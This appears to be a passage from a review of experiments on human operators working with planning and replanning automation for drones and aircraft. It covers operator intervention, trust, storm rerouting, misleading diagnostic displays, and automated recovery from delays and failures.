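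The conditions were also mild, and Cummings and colleagues describe them as narrow. The experimenters assumed that no vehicle could be destroyed. The planner allowed for uncertainty about the targets, but not about the vehicles' health or capabilities, or about whether they would complete their tasks. The experiment mainly tested one of the causes of brittleness described earlier, a short planning horizon. People corrected the planner's short-sighted search, but the experiment provides no evidence that they could rescue a mission after an engine failure or a change in the weather.

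The same research group also tested a human-computer scheduling system outdoors with several real vehicles. *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports these flight tests and discusses how environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures affected the system. Such tests can show how much the operator improved performance only if they also measure the automation working alone.

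### How replanning too often does harm

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) includes the 22 operators missing from the comparison in its wider analysis. Across the whole group, rapid replanning could cause a high workload and eventually worsen the system's performance. The operators mentioned earlier, who did harm by refusing to work with the automation, ignored the planner's prompts and imposed their own rapid replans.

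The collaborators changed almost a third of the plans they saw. They agreed with the planner about when to consider a new plan but often disagreed about its contents. An organisation that judged its operators by how often they accepted the software's proposals would therefore be unable to tell helpful intervention from harmful intervention, at least on this test bed.

Frequent replanning probably does harm in two ways. Each visit to the replanning screen takes the operator away from identifying targets. Replanning may also reduce the area searched, by releasing new tasks that use up the vehicles' spare time. The obedient baseline supports the second explanation, because its operator replanned almost without effort and the team still searched less ground at 30-second intervals than at 120-second intervals.

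Nobody assigned the participants to ignore the planner, so the direction of cause and effect is less certain for them. An operator whose mission was going badly may have replanned more often in response. Attitudes and experience also differed between the groups. Cummings and colleagues associate poor performance with negative attitudes to drones, and found that people with video-game experience tended to collaborate more. None of the nine collaborators had military experience, and participants with military experience tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. Choosing operators by military experience would still be rash, because Clare cites the 2010 study as finding no difference in performance or workload between people with and without it.

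About 35% of participants in the first experiment had found the planner frustrating, and many had ignored its timing. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) therefore let 29 operators decide how often the software interrupted them. A dial let them set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off. Each operator ran three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

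Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value strongly influenced their settings. When the dial began at 30 seconds, the median operator's average setting over the mission was still 30 seconds. When it began at 45, the median was 45, and when it began at 120, the median was about 93. Of the 29 operators, 21 changed the 120-second interval, 17 changed the 30-second one, and 16 changed the 45-second one. Clare and colleagues suggest that people may have been too bored to wait two minutes for the next plan.

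In missions that began with 30-second prompts, operators found the fewest targets and the vehicles tracked targets for the least time. The number of hostile targets destroyed was highest in missions that began with 45-second prompts. Human guidance had not improved tracking in the first experiment, but these results suggest that it can make tracking worse when the prompt is badly chosen.

It is less clear how the starting value worsened performance. On average, operators opened the replanning screen about equally often whichever setting they started with, so more replanning alone does not explain the worse results in missions that started with the 30-second setting. The interval operators chose did not correlate with their results either. Perhaps the alerts were distracting even when operators didn't act on them. The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not separate the effect of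 an alert from the effect of the plan it announced.

The dial helped with workload. In the first experiment, operators were busier when the fixed intervals were shorter, but with the dial they were about equally busy in all three conditions. This is a benefit where overload is a danger. However, the dial did not improve overall performance, and because its starting value influenced the intervals operators chose, designers still make much of the choice for them.

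### Changing the planner's goals

Clare and colleagues tested their adjustable objective function by dividing 30 people equally among three versions of OPS-USERS: one with a fixed function, one that allowed a single goal at a time, and one that allowed any combination of goals. The available goals were covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

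The software gave each selected goal a weight of 1 and most of the others a weight of 0.05. Destroying targets had a weight of zero unless the operator selected it, so that the planner could not schedule a strike on its own. Selecting a goal could also cancel an operator's other interventions. If an operator gave priority to covering new ground, the vehicles ignored the operator's own search tasks, because the software now scored plans on how much unsearched ground they covered.

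Each person ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders began with searching for new targets without destroying anything and ended with destroying all hostile targets. The mission with changing orders comes closer to the shifting priorities that make a fixed planner brittle, so an adjustable objective function should have had an advantage there.

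Overall, the three versions did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking or hostile targets destroyed. Ten people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that control over the objective function greatly improves results. But in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the main order was to find new targets, users of the single-goal version found more of them than either of the other groups.

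The most serious mistakes occurred with the version that let users select only one goal at a time. Three of its ten users destroyed a hostile target during the first half of the mission, when their orders forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did. Users of this version changed goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think the extra switching made errors more likely. An operator who wants to both track targets and save fuel has to keep alternating between the two goals, and may choose the wrong one at each change. Three errors are too few to confirm this explanation, and the study did not establish whether inexperience or poor training caused them.

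People who could combine goals understood the mission better than those with a fixed objective function. They answered questions about it more accurately and were better at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also replied faster to some of the messages in the changing mission, which suggests they had attention to spare. They rated their own performance highest of the three groups, although their mission results were no better. An organisation that relied on operators' opinions to choose between these versions would have overestimated the benefit of the extra control.

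Some participants remained dissatisfied even with that control. One who could combine goals wrote of having to "trick it into doing things", and another participant could not see why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. The participants knew little about the software's constraints, so their complaints don't show that the plans were bad, but similar frustration or confusion can lead an operator to intervene in a sound plan.

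The experiment never tested the planner without guidance. Even the operators with a fixed objective function could edit schedules and create search tasks, so the experiment measured the value of giving one more control to people who already had several. Clare and colleagues also leave open whether the operators achieved more than automation could or just picked better weights than the designers did. If they just picked better weights, software could use those weights from the start.

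### Trust and the amount of intervention

The size of the differences between operators suggests that skill and judgement matter at least as much as the controls. In an earlier OPS-USERS experiment, the operators Clare classes as high performers had searched 76.6% of the area by the end of the mission, and the low performers 53.2%. Sorting people by their results is bound to produce a gap, some of it due to luck, but the high performers covered 44% more ground than the low performers, a larger difference than the 30% between guided and unguided searching in the 2012 comparison.

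In Clare's computer model, trust explains part of this variation. An operator compares how well the mission seems to be going with how well it ought to be going. If the two differ, the operator trusts the planner less and intervenes more, which improves the search until the workload becomes too high and the interventions stop helping. In the model, an operator who trusts the planner too much leaves its mistakes uncorrected, and one who trusts it far too little is overloaded.

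To test the model, Clare recruited 48 people and tried to change their trust in the planner after training them. One group read favourable comments from previous users, who had called the scheduler fast, intuitive and smart. A second group read complaints that it made poor decisions, and a third read nothing. The users who wrote the favourable comments had rated the planner's schedules 12% above average, and those who wrote the complaints had rated them 23% below. Based on these ratings, which suggested how far the comments might shift trust, the model predicted that teams would search 60.3% of the area after favourable comments, 62.7% with no comments and 68.6% after complaints.

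The experiment's clearest result was among people who often played computer games. They tended to trust the automation too much, and those who had read the complaints achieved 10% better system performance than those who had read the praise. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* also reports this gain and suggests reminding operators during training and throughout missions. The model predicted the direction of the effect, but the result comes from a subgroup of 48 people divided among three conditions, so the size of the gain could easily change in a larger study.

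This result complicates the earlier finding about gamers. They were more willing to work with the planner, and in the first experiment that willingness was associated with better performance, but it can also lead operators to accept weak plans out of habit. The best operators on this test bed seem to have considered the planner's proposals regularly and expected some of them to need changing.

Reading complaints about the planner helped because the complaints were partly true. Earlier work had found the planner's schedules good but not optimal, so an operator who doubted them had room to improve them, especially in the search. An operator with the same doubts about the planner's tracking would have had little to improve and more opportunity to interfere with what already worked. The right amount of trust therefore differs between tasks, even within one mission.

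## Simulator experiments with bad weather and equipment failures

Unlike the OPS-USERS experiments, some simulator studies have included bad weather, structural damage and faulty software. Participants often handled situations well that the software would have got wrong, but wrong advice from software also led experienced pilots into serious errors.

None of these experiments tested the automation alone under the same conditions. In two of them, involving storms and a false engine warning, the software's choice is known, so readers can work out what would have happened if nobody had overruled it. The others measured only how well people coped or how much one aid helped them compared with another.

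### Rerouting flights around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights with storms ahead. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order.

The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool. Every version showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the fuel use and arrival time for any route. In the sketching version, the pilot drew routes by clicking on navigation points. The constraints version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed a route free of turbulence and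 rain as soon as the computer detected a problem.

The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it did not favor routes that stayed well clear of a storm that might move. Layton and colleagues included one case in which this led to poor advice. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer automatically proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A western route was better, and the computer would propose it if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

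| Flight | Computer's proposal | Sketching pilots who chose it | Constraints pilots who chose it | Automatic pilots who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable route close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Efficient northern route | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
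| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Northern route, slightly faster but with the storm moving towards it | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(For the Joliet and New Orleans flights, the table counts any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's.)

If the computer had followed its own proposal for the flight to San Antonio, it would have taken a poor route every time. When pilots saw the proposal and made the decision, they avoided that route on six flights in ten, so having a pilot decide helped. Pilots who had to draw their own routes avoided it nine times in ten, but one of them still chose a poor one, going east around the whole storm and using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

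The flight to Joliet had the opposite result. Tailwinds blew to the north and headwinds to the south, yet four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display. They would have done better to accept a route from the computer.

The better version therefore depends on how often the computer gives poor advice. Suppose one flight in 50 resembles the San Antonio case and the other 49 the Joliet case. Automatic proposals would save 49 × 0.4 × 8, or about 157 minutes of flying, and would send an extra 0.3 flights between the storms. That is nearly nine hours saved for each extra flight on the dangerous route, which few airlines would consider worthwhile if the danger was serious.

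The groups were too small to estimate the risk reliably. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route, but the comparison is between four pilots and one. If the designs made no difference, at most one of those five pilots would still be in the sketching group about 15% of the time by chance. The evidence that the tool affected pilots' choices is much stronger for the Portland flight, where the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.004), although none of the routes they chose was bad.

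Neither route was clearly correct for the New Orleans flight. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took 3 minutes longer, but it stayed farther from a storm that was drifting northeast. A third of the pilots thought the added safety was worth the extra fuel and time.

### Why an early proposal narrowed the search

The records of the pilots' work show that some with automatic proposals chose the poor route even after looking at alternatives, so they were not trusting the computer blindly. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots in this group examined routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the constraints version.

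Several of these pilots produced the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They returned to the eastern route because it was already on the screen. They did not examine the uncertainty about the storms on either side of the eastern route, or compare the two routes on every factor that mattered. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

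A proposal also affected which parts of the map pilots examined closely. To draw a northern route on the Portland flight, a sketching pilot had to zoom in on a junction near the storm to choose the next navigation point, and could then see that one of the legs ran near the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a route that stayed farther away, and some of them wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved north. Most pilots who received a complete route checked it on the national map, where it looked clear, and skipped the close look during which the sketching pilots had begun to doubt the forecast.

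Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic advice might reduce attention to uncertainty, but they did not foresee this effect on the Portland flight. They acknowledge that they themselves had paid too little attention to the possibility that the storm would move. General warnings about over-reliance would not have helped them find the problem. They recommend working out in detail what a user will look at and do with each design in each scenario.

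Making pilots do more of the work did not always protect them from poor choices either. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route compared only the next leg at each junction and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. A planner with a short horizon makes the same kind of mistake.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for brittle software. The San Antonio flight shows how the software's proposal can weaken this safeguard, which relies on the person applying their own expertise.

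### Criticism instead of recommendation

Software can also wait for the user to make a plan and then criticise it, so the user assesses the situation without an early proposal to rely on. The sketching tool was a mild version of this approach. It calculated the consequences of the pilot's own route but did not warn the pilot if the route was unwise. Its users chose the poor San Antonio route least often. Layton and colleagues suggest adding an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing problem.

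The alert would need to account for uncertainty in the forecast. A program that treated the forecast as certain would find nothing wrong with the eastern route, and a pilot might take the lack of a warning as approval. The program could still warn a pilot on the Joliet flight about the headwinds to the south. Criticism therefore works best against mistakes the software can recognise. When the software misses a mistake, it at least avoids showing the user a bad plan of its own.

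*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) reports a simulator study of a computer aid for airline pilots who had to plan a safe path to a runway in an emergency and then fly it. The aid represented a plan as a list of actions, such as turning to a heading or descending to an altitude, and simulated the rest of the flight to predict where those actions would lead. This usually took less than two seconds for a 30-minute flight. When the aid only checked plans that the pilots had entered, it significantly worsened their performance and workload.

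In 6 of the 72 simulator runs, pilots could not establish a stable approach to the runway, so they did need help. Pritchett concludes that a usable aid must be able to propose safe paths. But the study used plans written in advance and did not test whether software could produce good ones during an emergency. The right path also depended on the type of emergency. Pilots were willing to exceed the aircraft's normal limits to land sooner in some cases but not in others.

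These results are compatible with those of Layton and colleagues. A pilot with a storm some distance ahead has time to draw a route and consider objections to it, whereas a pilot with a failing aircraft has to take attention away from flying to enter a plan. Layton and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not test: the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They warn that pilots may then overlook a better route that the computer has missed.

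### A warning display with the wrong diagnosis

Pritchett's report also covers an experiment with twelve Army helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator. An added screen diagnosed equipment problems while the normal instruments continued to work. Over 14 scenarios, the pilots faced failures that began without warning, including engine trouble, a loss of hydraulic pressure and a fire light that came on when there was no fire.

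The pilots needed little help with most of these failures. They responded correctly in 122 of 132 cases (92%), largely because they had trained for common failures. They found more detailed diagnoses helpful up to a point, but were less likely to say the screen had sped up their decisions when it also gave recovery instructions.

In the thirteenth scenario, the screen correctly reported that a rotor blade was about to fail, which the normal instruments could not show. In the last scenario, the screen wrongly reported a broken shaft in the second engine and gave instructions to shut that engine down. In fact, the first engine was losing power, and the second was keeping the helicopter in the air. A quick look at the engine-speed readings could seem to confirm the screen's diagnosis, but the torque readings (the turning force from each engine) contradicted it.

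Five pilots ignored the screen and dealt with the real failure. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the instructions but noticed the conflict and recovered. The last pilot reduced power on the good engine, could not resolve the conflict, and landed without taking further action.

Any pilot who followed the screen to the end would have crashed, so the other eight pilots prevented an accident by not doing so. All twelve had handled a similar failure correctly earlier in the experiment, so the false diagnosis probably caused at least some of the four crashes. Fatigue may also have contributed, because this scenario always came last. Flying experience did not explain which pilots made the mistake.

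The thirteenth scenario may have made the problem worse. It gave pilots a good reason to trust the screen when the other instruments showed nothing, but not when their readings conflicted with it. An operator under pressure can easily miss that difference, and training on both situations might make it clearer.

### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues describe the Emergency Landing Planner, which NASA developed to help pilots of damaged airliners choose where to land once they have regained control. The planner ranks the available runways by risk and draws a route to each. It considers the weather, the length and condition of the runway, how well the damaged aircraft can turn or slow down, the emergency services at the airport, and the danger to people living under the approach.

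To find the routes, the software places 1,000 points in the airspace and connects each to its 100 nearest neighbours. It estimates the risk of flying along each connection and searches for the safest paths. The whole calculation takes less than six seconds, so the software can repeat it if the aircraft moves or the weather changes. But it assumes that the damaged aircraft's limits are known, which is reasonable for a standard engine failure but much less so for unusual structural damage.

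Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues tested the Emergency Landing Planner in 2010 with five crews of professional airline pilots in a full-motion simulator (*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*). Each crew flew 16 scenarios over two days. One to three minutes into each flight, the experimenters introduced damage to the left wing or to the vertical or horizontal part of the tail. The crew then had the full planner, a list of airports ranked by risk but without routes, or a simple list of airports grouped by runway length.

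In mild weather, the full planner did not measurably improve the crews' performance, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and they could find it without help. In poor weather, it generally helped them decide faster. In a few especially difficult scenarios, crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with the simple list, but 4–5 minutes with the planner.

The planner became more useful in severe weather, but not when the aircraft was severely damaged. The researchers suspect this was because a separate automatic controller kept the damaged aircraft stable, which gave crews more time to consider their options than if they had been struggling to keep control. How well an operator chooses a new plan can therefore depend on automation that has nothing to do with planning.

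The planner's recommendation was sometimes better than the crews' own choice. A 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs attracted several crews despite blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind. The planner ranked it low, and nearly every crew that chose it lost control during the approach or landing. The planner's top choice had a runway of only 7,000 feet but good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews who went there were generally successful.

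But the pilots also knew things the planner did not account for. When the aircraft was hard to control, they preferred gentler turns, a longer straight approach and smoother ground near the runway. The researchers also found that the planner underestimated the danger of landing at high speed and of crosswinds with a damaged rudder. A crew that always followed the planner's advice would have avoided Colorado Springs but might have flown a poor route in another case.

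These findings come from a small sample, and the crews became familiar with the airports and types of damage through repetition. They also grew tired, and some crashed in easier scenarios during the second afternoon. The crews made the final decision with each of the three aids, so Meuleau and colleagues measured how much a planner helps a crew without testing whether a crew improves on a planner acting alone.

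NASA later adapted the software for ground staff who handle weather diversions, medical emergencies and less critical equipment failures. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues describe a study in which four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitored about 40 simulated aircraft in each of two 50-minute scenarios, with six abnormal events per scenario. In one scenario, the participants had extra tools that showed the reasons for the planner's recommendations, let them change how much each factor counted, and provided checklists that divided the work between person and machine.

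Participants were more confident that they had chosen the right diversion when they had these tools, with an average rating of 7.83 compared with 6.33 without them. They also preferred the tools for keeping track of the situation and reducing workload. But Brandt and colleagues report only participants' opinions, which do not show whether the diversions were better. Such opinions had been a poor guide to results in the OPS-USERS experiment with adjustable goals.

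### A reconnaissance team with an unreliable pilot

An operator may have to deal with a faulty machine repeatedly and learn to work around it. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) studied this with 22 teams flying a simulated reconnaissance drone. Each team had two recruited participants, a navigator and a photographer, who communicated by text with what they believed was a software pilot. The pilot was actually a trained researcher in another room, imitating software with limited language skills.

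Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, with 11 or 12 targets to photograph per mission. The first mission had no planned failures. In each later mission, the experimenters introduced one problem with a display and one with the pilot. A display might stop showing the drone's speed and altitude, which a teammate could solve by sending the missing figures. The pilot might misunderstand a destination or leave a target before the photographer had taken a picture, so the participants had to repeat the information or tell the pilot to go back.

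In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack also made the pilot fly towards enemy territory. The team could stop this by contacting an intelligence officer. Neither participant could take over the controls, so they had to recognise the problem and send a useful message.

Lematta analysed 19 of the teams and grouped them by performance. The five best teams overcame an average of 1.80 failures per mission, the seven in the middle 1.43, and the seven weakest 1.15. The grouping was based partly on how many failures teams overcame, so these averages show how much the teams varied but not why.

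Lematta looked for the reason by counting messages whose content, sender or recipient was new for that team, leaving out routine exchanges about targets. The best teams sent an average of 45.6 new messages per mission, the middle teams 22.5 and the weakest teams 36.5. New ways of communicating may help when the usual ones fail, but the weakest teams also used more of them than the middle teams did. The content and timing of messages may have mattered more than whether they were new. The evidence is tentative because the study was small and used a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

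The middle teams photographed targets almost as efficiently as the best teams, scoring 898 out of 1,000 compared with 904. An employer who tested operators only on routine photography could hardly tell these groups apart, even though their overall mission scores differed considerably.

Only the human teammates could solve the problems in this experiment. The results show that some people cope with a faulty machine much better than others, but not how much people would add to a machine that could detect and correct its own errors. A program that detected a missing altitude reading and requested it would have removed one of the tasks on which the teams differed.

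### An automated pilot that failed without warning

A 2024 study at Georgia Tech included failures that the experimenters had not planned. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues recruited 28 people to identify ships from a simulated surveillance aircraft. An automated pilot flew the aircraft, and participants could redirect it by setting a new waypoint. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

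With one version of the automated pilot, the aircraft followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around enemy ships. The other version avoided the ships automatically. It used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits how quickly an aircraft can approach a forbidden area. If *h* measures how far the aircraft is outside a ship's weapons range, with zero at the boundary, the rule is:

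*rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)*

Here α(h) sets the fastest permitted approach, which falls to zero at the boundary. If, for illustration, α(h) were 2% of the remaining distance per second, an aircraft 5,000 metres outside the range could approach it at up to 100 metres per second, and an aircraft 1,000 metres outside at up to 20 metres per second. The software looks for a command that obeys this rule for every enemy ship and changes the intended flight path as little as possible.

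When the ranges of several ships overlapped or the ships closed in on the aircraft, sometimes no command satisfied every rule. The automated pilot then continued towards the danger without warning anyone. Participants who did not notice and redirect it in time suffered damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute five unusually high damage scores to these failures.

Automatic avoidance still reduced damage overall when there were many ships, but missions took longer. It also made results more consistent. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for damage and mission time, the middle half of the results spanned 0.057 with automatic avoidance and 0.163 without it. The experimenters did not run either automated pilot without a participant, so we cannot calculate how much damage the participants prevented.

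Participants may also have understood the situation less well when the aircraft avoided ships by itself. In the busy scenarios, 44.4% correctly answered a question about what had happened, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer around the ships themselves. But Agbeyibor and colleagues asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships when avoidance was automatic, and how many red targets had appeared when it was manual. Some of the gap could therefore come from one question being harder than the other.

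Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with automatic avoidance as without it, so any loss of awareness was not because they had stopped looking at the screen. Even participants who knew where the aircraft and ships were might not have noticed that the avoidance software had stopped working, since the aircraft could look normal until it was close to danger.

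This failure would have been easier to report than the flaw in the flight-planning tool, because the avoidance software could detect when it had failed to find a safe command, whereas the planning tool could not detect a wrong forecast. An alarm at the moment of failure would have alerted the participant to take over, but the participant would still have needed enough time and a clear enough path to escape.

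## How much automated replanning recovers without a human

Whatever replanning software recovers by itself counts towards the automation-only baseline, so better software leaves less for an operator to add. The planner in OPS-USERS did not account for vehicle failures. Newer planners respond to wind, delays, lost drones and broken equipment, and simulations from 2024 to 2026 have tested them without human intervention. The software recovered from nearly all small disruptions and some large ones. However, its designers chose the disruptions, so they knew what the software should watch for.

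### How a replanner works

Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, pair a drone with a ground robot that drives along roads and serves as a mobile charger. The drone must visit a set of sites and meet the robot before its battery runs out. A planner trained by trial and error chooses the order of the sites and the meeting points. Because even a small delay can make the drone miss a meeting, a second program, the replanner, works through these steps during the flight:

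1. It compares each vehicle's progress with the expected finishing time of its current action.
2. If an action overruns or a vehicle misses a waypoint, it calculates how much longer the drone may fly: *time left = safety factor × full flight time − time already flown*. The safety factor is normally 0.9.
3. It keeps the plan if the drone can finish its route, and the robot can reach the agreed meeting point, in that time.
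4. Otherwise, it looks for another meeting point that both can reach. If there is none, it removes the last site from the drone's route and looks again, and so on.
5. If every shortened route fails, it raises the safety factor to 0.95 and tries once more. As a last resort, it lands the drone on the spot and sends the robot towards it.

Suppose the drone can fly for 100 seconds and has flown for 40. It has 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 seconds left. If the rest of its route would take 58 seconds, the replanner might drop the last site, which shortens the rest to 47 seconds, and the team carries on.

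Mondal and colleagues tested the replanner in a simulator, on three missions with ten sites and eight possible meeting points each. They added wind gusts and positioning errors, and made the drone fly 15% slower than the planner assumed. They called a flight "risky" if its planned duration was above 80 of the permitted 90 seconds. Replanning reduced the share of risky flights that exceeded 90 seconds from 83.33% to 20.00%, and the average gap between planned and actual duration fell from 14.3% to 1.43%.

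The improvement is large, but a large improvement was possible because a typical risky flight would break the limit unless something shortened it. An overrun of 14.3% makes an 80-second flight last about 91 seconds. The samples may also have been very small, since 83.33% is five flights out of six and 20% is one in five.

The violation rate also does not count the sites that the drone skips. In one flight that Mondal and colleagues describe, the replanner dropped one site after the first delay and another after the second. It always cuts from the end of the route, however important the last site is. The second cut suggests that the plan made after the first delay did not allow for the drone being slow and therefore late on every leg.

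### Delays in a larger team

In a large team, one late drone can hold up others waiting to work with it. In *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios*, Calvo and Capitán (2024) simulated ten drones with 50 tasks, such as inspecting solar panels or delivering tools to workers. Some tasks needed several drones at once, and others needed one drone to take over from another.

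The software first tries to repair the schedule by using up waiting time. If a drone was due to wait three minutes before a task but arrives two minutes late, it waits one minute and no other drone is affected. If it arrives five minutes late, the task starts two minutes late and any partner has to wait two minutes longer. The software carries the remaining delay through the whole schedule in the same way, then checks every drone's battery. It computes a new plan if a battery would run out, if new tasks arrive, or if the loss of a drone makes the old plan unworkable.

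Calvo and Capitán ran 200 trials with a short delay of 30 seconds to two minutes, and 200 with a long delay of 10 to 20 minutes at a charging stop.

| Method | Short delays recovered | Long delays recovered | Extra mission time after a short delay | Extra mission time after a long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 89.5% | 23% | 0.20% | 1.77% |
| New plan only | 100% | 45.5% | 1.74% | 4.28% |
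| Repair, then a new plan if needed | 100% | 45.5% | 0.60% | 3.65% |

(The extra time is an average over the trials in which each method succeeded, so the rows do not cover exactly the same trials.)

When delays were short, the combined method always recovered and the mission took less than 1% longer, so an operator had almost nothing to add. Trying a repair first also suits operators, who usually prefer to adjust waiting times because giving a task to a different drone requires new flight plans and complicates the safety checks.

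After a long delay, the software failed more than half the time. Calvo and Capitán explain that replanning can fail when the delayed drones have run out of battery and too few others remain to complete the mission. A better schedule would not help then, but a person could extend a deadline, cancel some tasks or send for another drone, none of which the software had the authority to do.

Some of the failures may also have had a solution that the software missed, because it uses an approximate method. An exact method would be far too slow. For missions with only two tasks and three drones, the exact method took an average of 24 minutes to find the best plan. The approximate method took 0.017 seconds and found an equally good plan in a quarter of the cases.

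### Lost vehicles and broken equipment

Losing a whole drone can be easy to handle for software that plans only a short way ahead. The method in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives each fixed-wing drone its next task only when it finishes the last one. When a drone fails, the others take on its remaining tasks, and the method can also handle new tasks that arrive at the same moment. One round of planning takes about 0.0003 seconds, but the paths are 9.57% longer than those from simulated annealing, a much slower search method that improves a plan through many random changes.

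No operator could match that speed, but it depends partly on simplifying assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume constant travel speed, no obstacles and enough fuel for every route. The fuel assumption removes the problem that the software could not solve after long delays in the solar-plant simulation.

A robot that loses one ability may still have others. One with a broken gripper, for example, can still take photographs. *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (Kalluraya, Zhou and Kantaros, 2024) describes software that keeps a list of each robot's working skills and reassigns the jobs that a failure affects. It can use a chain of swaps, in which one robot takes over a second robot's job so that the second can replace the one that failed. It tries to make as few reassignments as possible, to avoid disrupting the rest of the team.

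If the remaining robots cannot do every job, the software decides which ones to skip. Users give each job a penalty in advance, and the software chooses the plan with the lowest total:

*cost of the plan = sum of the penalties for the jobs it skips*

Suppose the penalty for skipping a job is 10 for photographing a leaking valve, 3 for opening a door and 1 for fetching a toolbox. If the robots can do only two of these jobs, they leave the toolbox. Breaking a safety rule has an infinite penalty, so the software never does it to complete a job.

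This is an improvement on dropping whichever site comes last. It still depends on human judgement, because people set the penalties before the mission starts. If someone later learns that the toolbox contains the only tool that fits the valve, the penalties are wrong and the software cannot detect the error. Kalluraya and colleagues also assume that a health-monitoring system detects every failure and that all the robots can communicate. Their method therefore starts after detection, which the human partner handled in the ship-identification experiment with the automated pilot.

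### Allowing for delays in the original plan

A cautious original plan can prevent much of the trouble that a replanner would otherwise have to fix. Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, study another drone that recharges on a ground vehicle. The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 10%, that the drone will run out of energy at some point in the mission. The planner then estimates, for each flight:

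*probability of finishing in time = Φ((flight-time limit − expected time) ÷ standard deviation)*

The standard deviation measures how much the flight time varies, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The planner estimates a similar probability for each of the ground vehicle's journeys to a meeting point and multiplies all the probabilities together. It divides the sites among enough flights to keep the product at 90% or more.

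In simulated missions with 20 to 50 sites, between 0.6% and 2% of these plans failed without any replanning. When the software replanned after every site, about 0.1% failed. Fowler and colleagues also tested an older planner, TERRA, which treats travel times as fixed. Even with its planning range shortened as a safety margin, TERRA failed in 7.6% of missions with 25 sites and 85% of those with 100. The new planner failed in at most 1.4% of the same missions without replanning, so most of the improvement came from the plan made before take-off.

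The calculation assumes that delays on different legs of a journey are independent, but delays caused by wind often are not. Suppose a flight has ten legs that take an average of 50 seconds each, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds per leg, and the limit is 550 seconds. If the delays are independent, they partly cancel out, so the standard deviation for the whole flight is 5 × √10, or about 16 seconds, and the chance of exceeding the limit is below one in 1,000. If one steady wind affects every leg equally, the standard deviation is 50 seconds and the chance is about 16%. The failure rates that Fowler and colleagues report come from runs with independent delays, so they do not measure the risk from a steady wind.

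### Exception handlers

The planners described so far detect trouble when something takes too long or stops working. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, deals with a scenario that the main planning model does not contain. Their driverless car has a navigation program that assumes an empty road and several exception handlers, which are small separate programs that each deal with one class of unexpected event.

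A supervising program decides which of these programs should run. It keeps a probability for each possibility: no obstacle, a static obstacle such as a parked car, a dynamic one such as a rubbish lorry that stops and starts, or an erratic one such as an animal. It updates these probabilities with each new observation. Suppose it gives a vehicle ahead a 60% chance of being parked and a 40% chance of being a rubbish lorry, and the vehicle then seems to move. If a lorry would do so half the time, and the sensors wrongly report movement from a parked car 2% of the time, the new probability of a lorry is:

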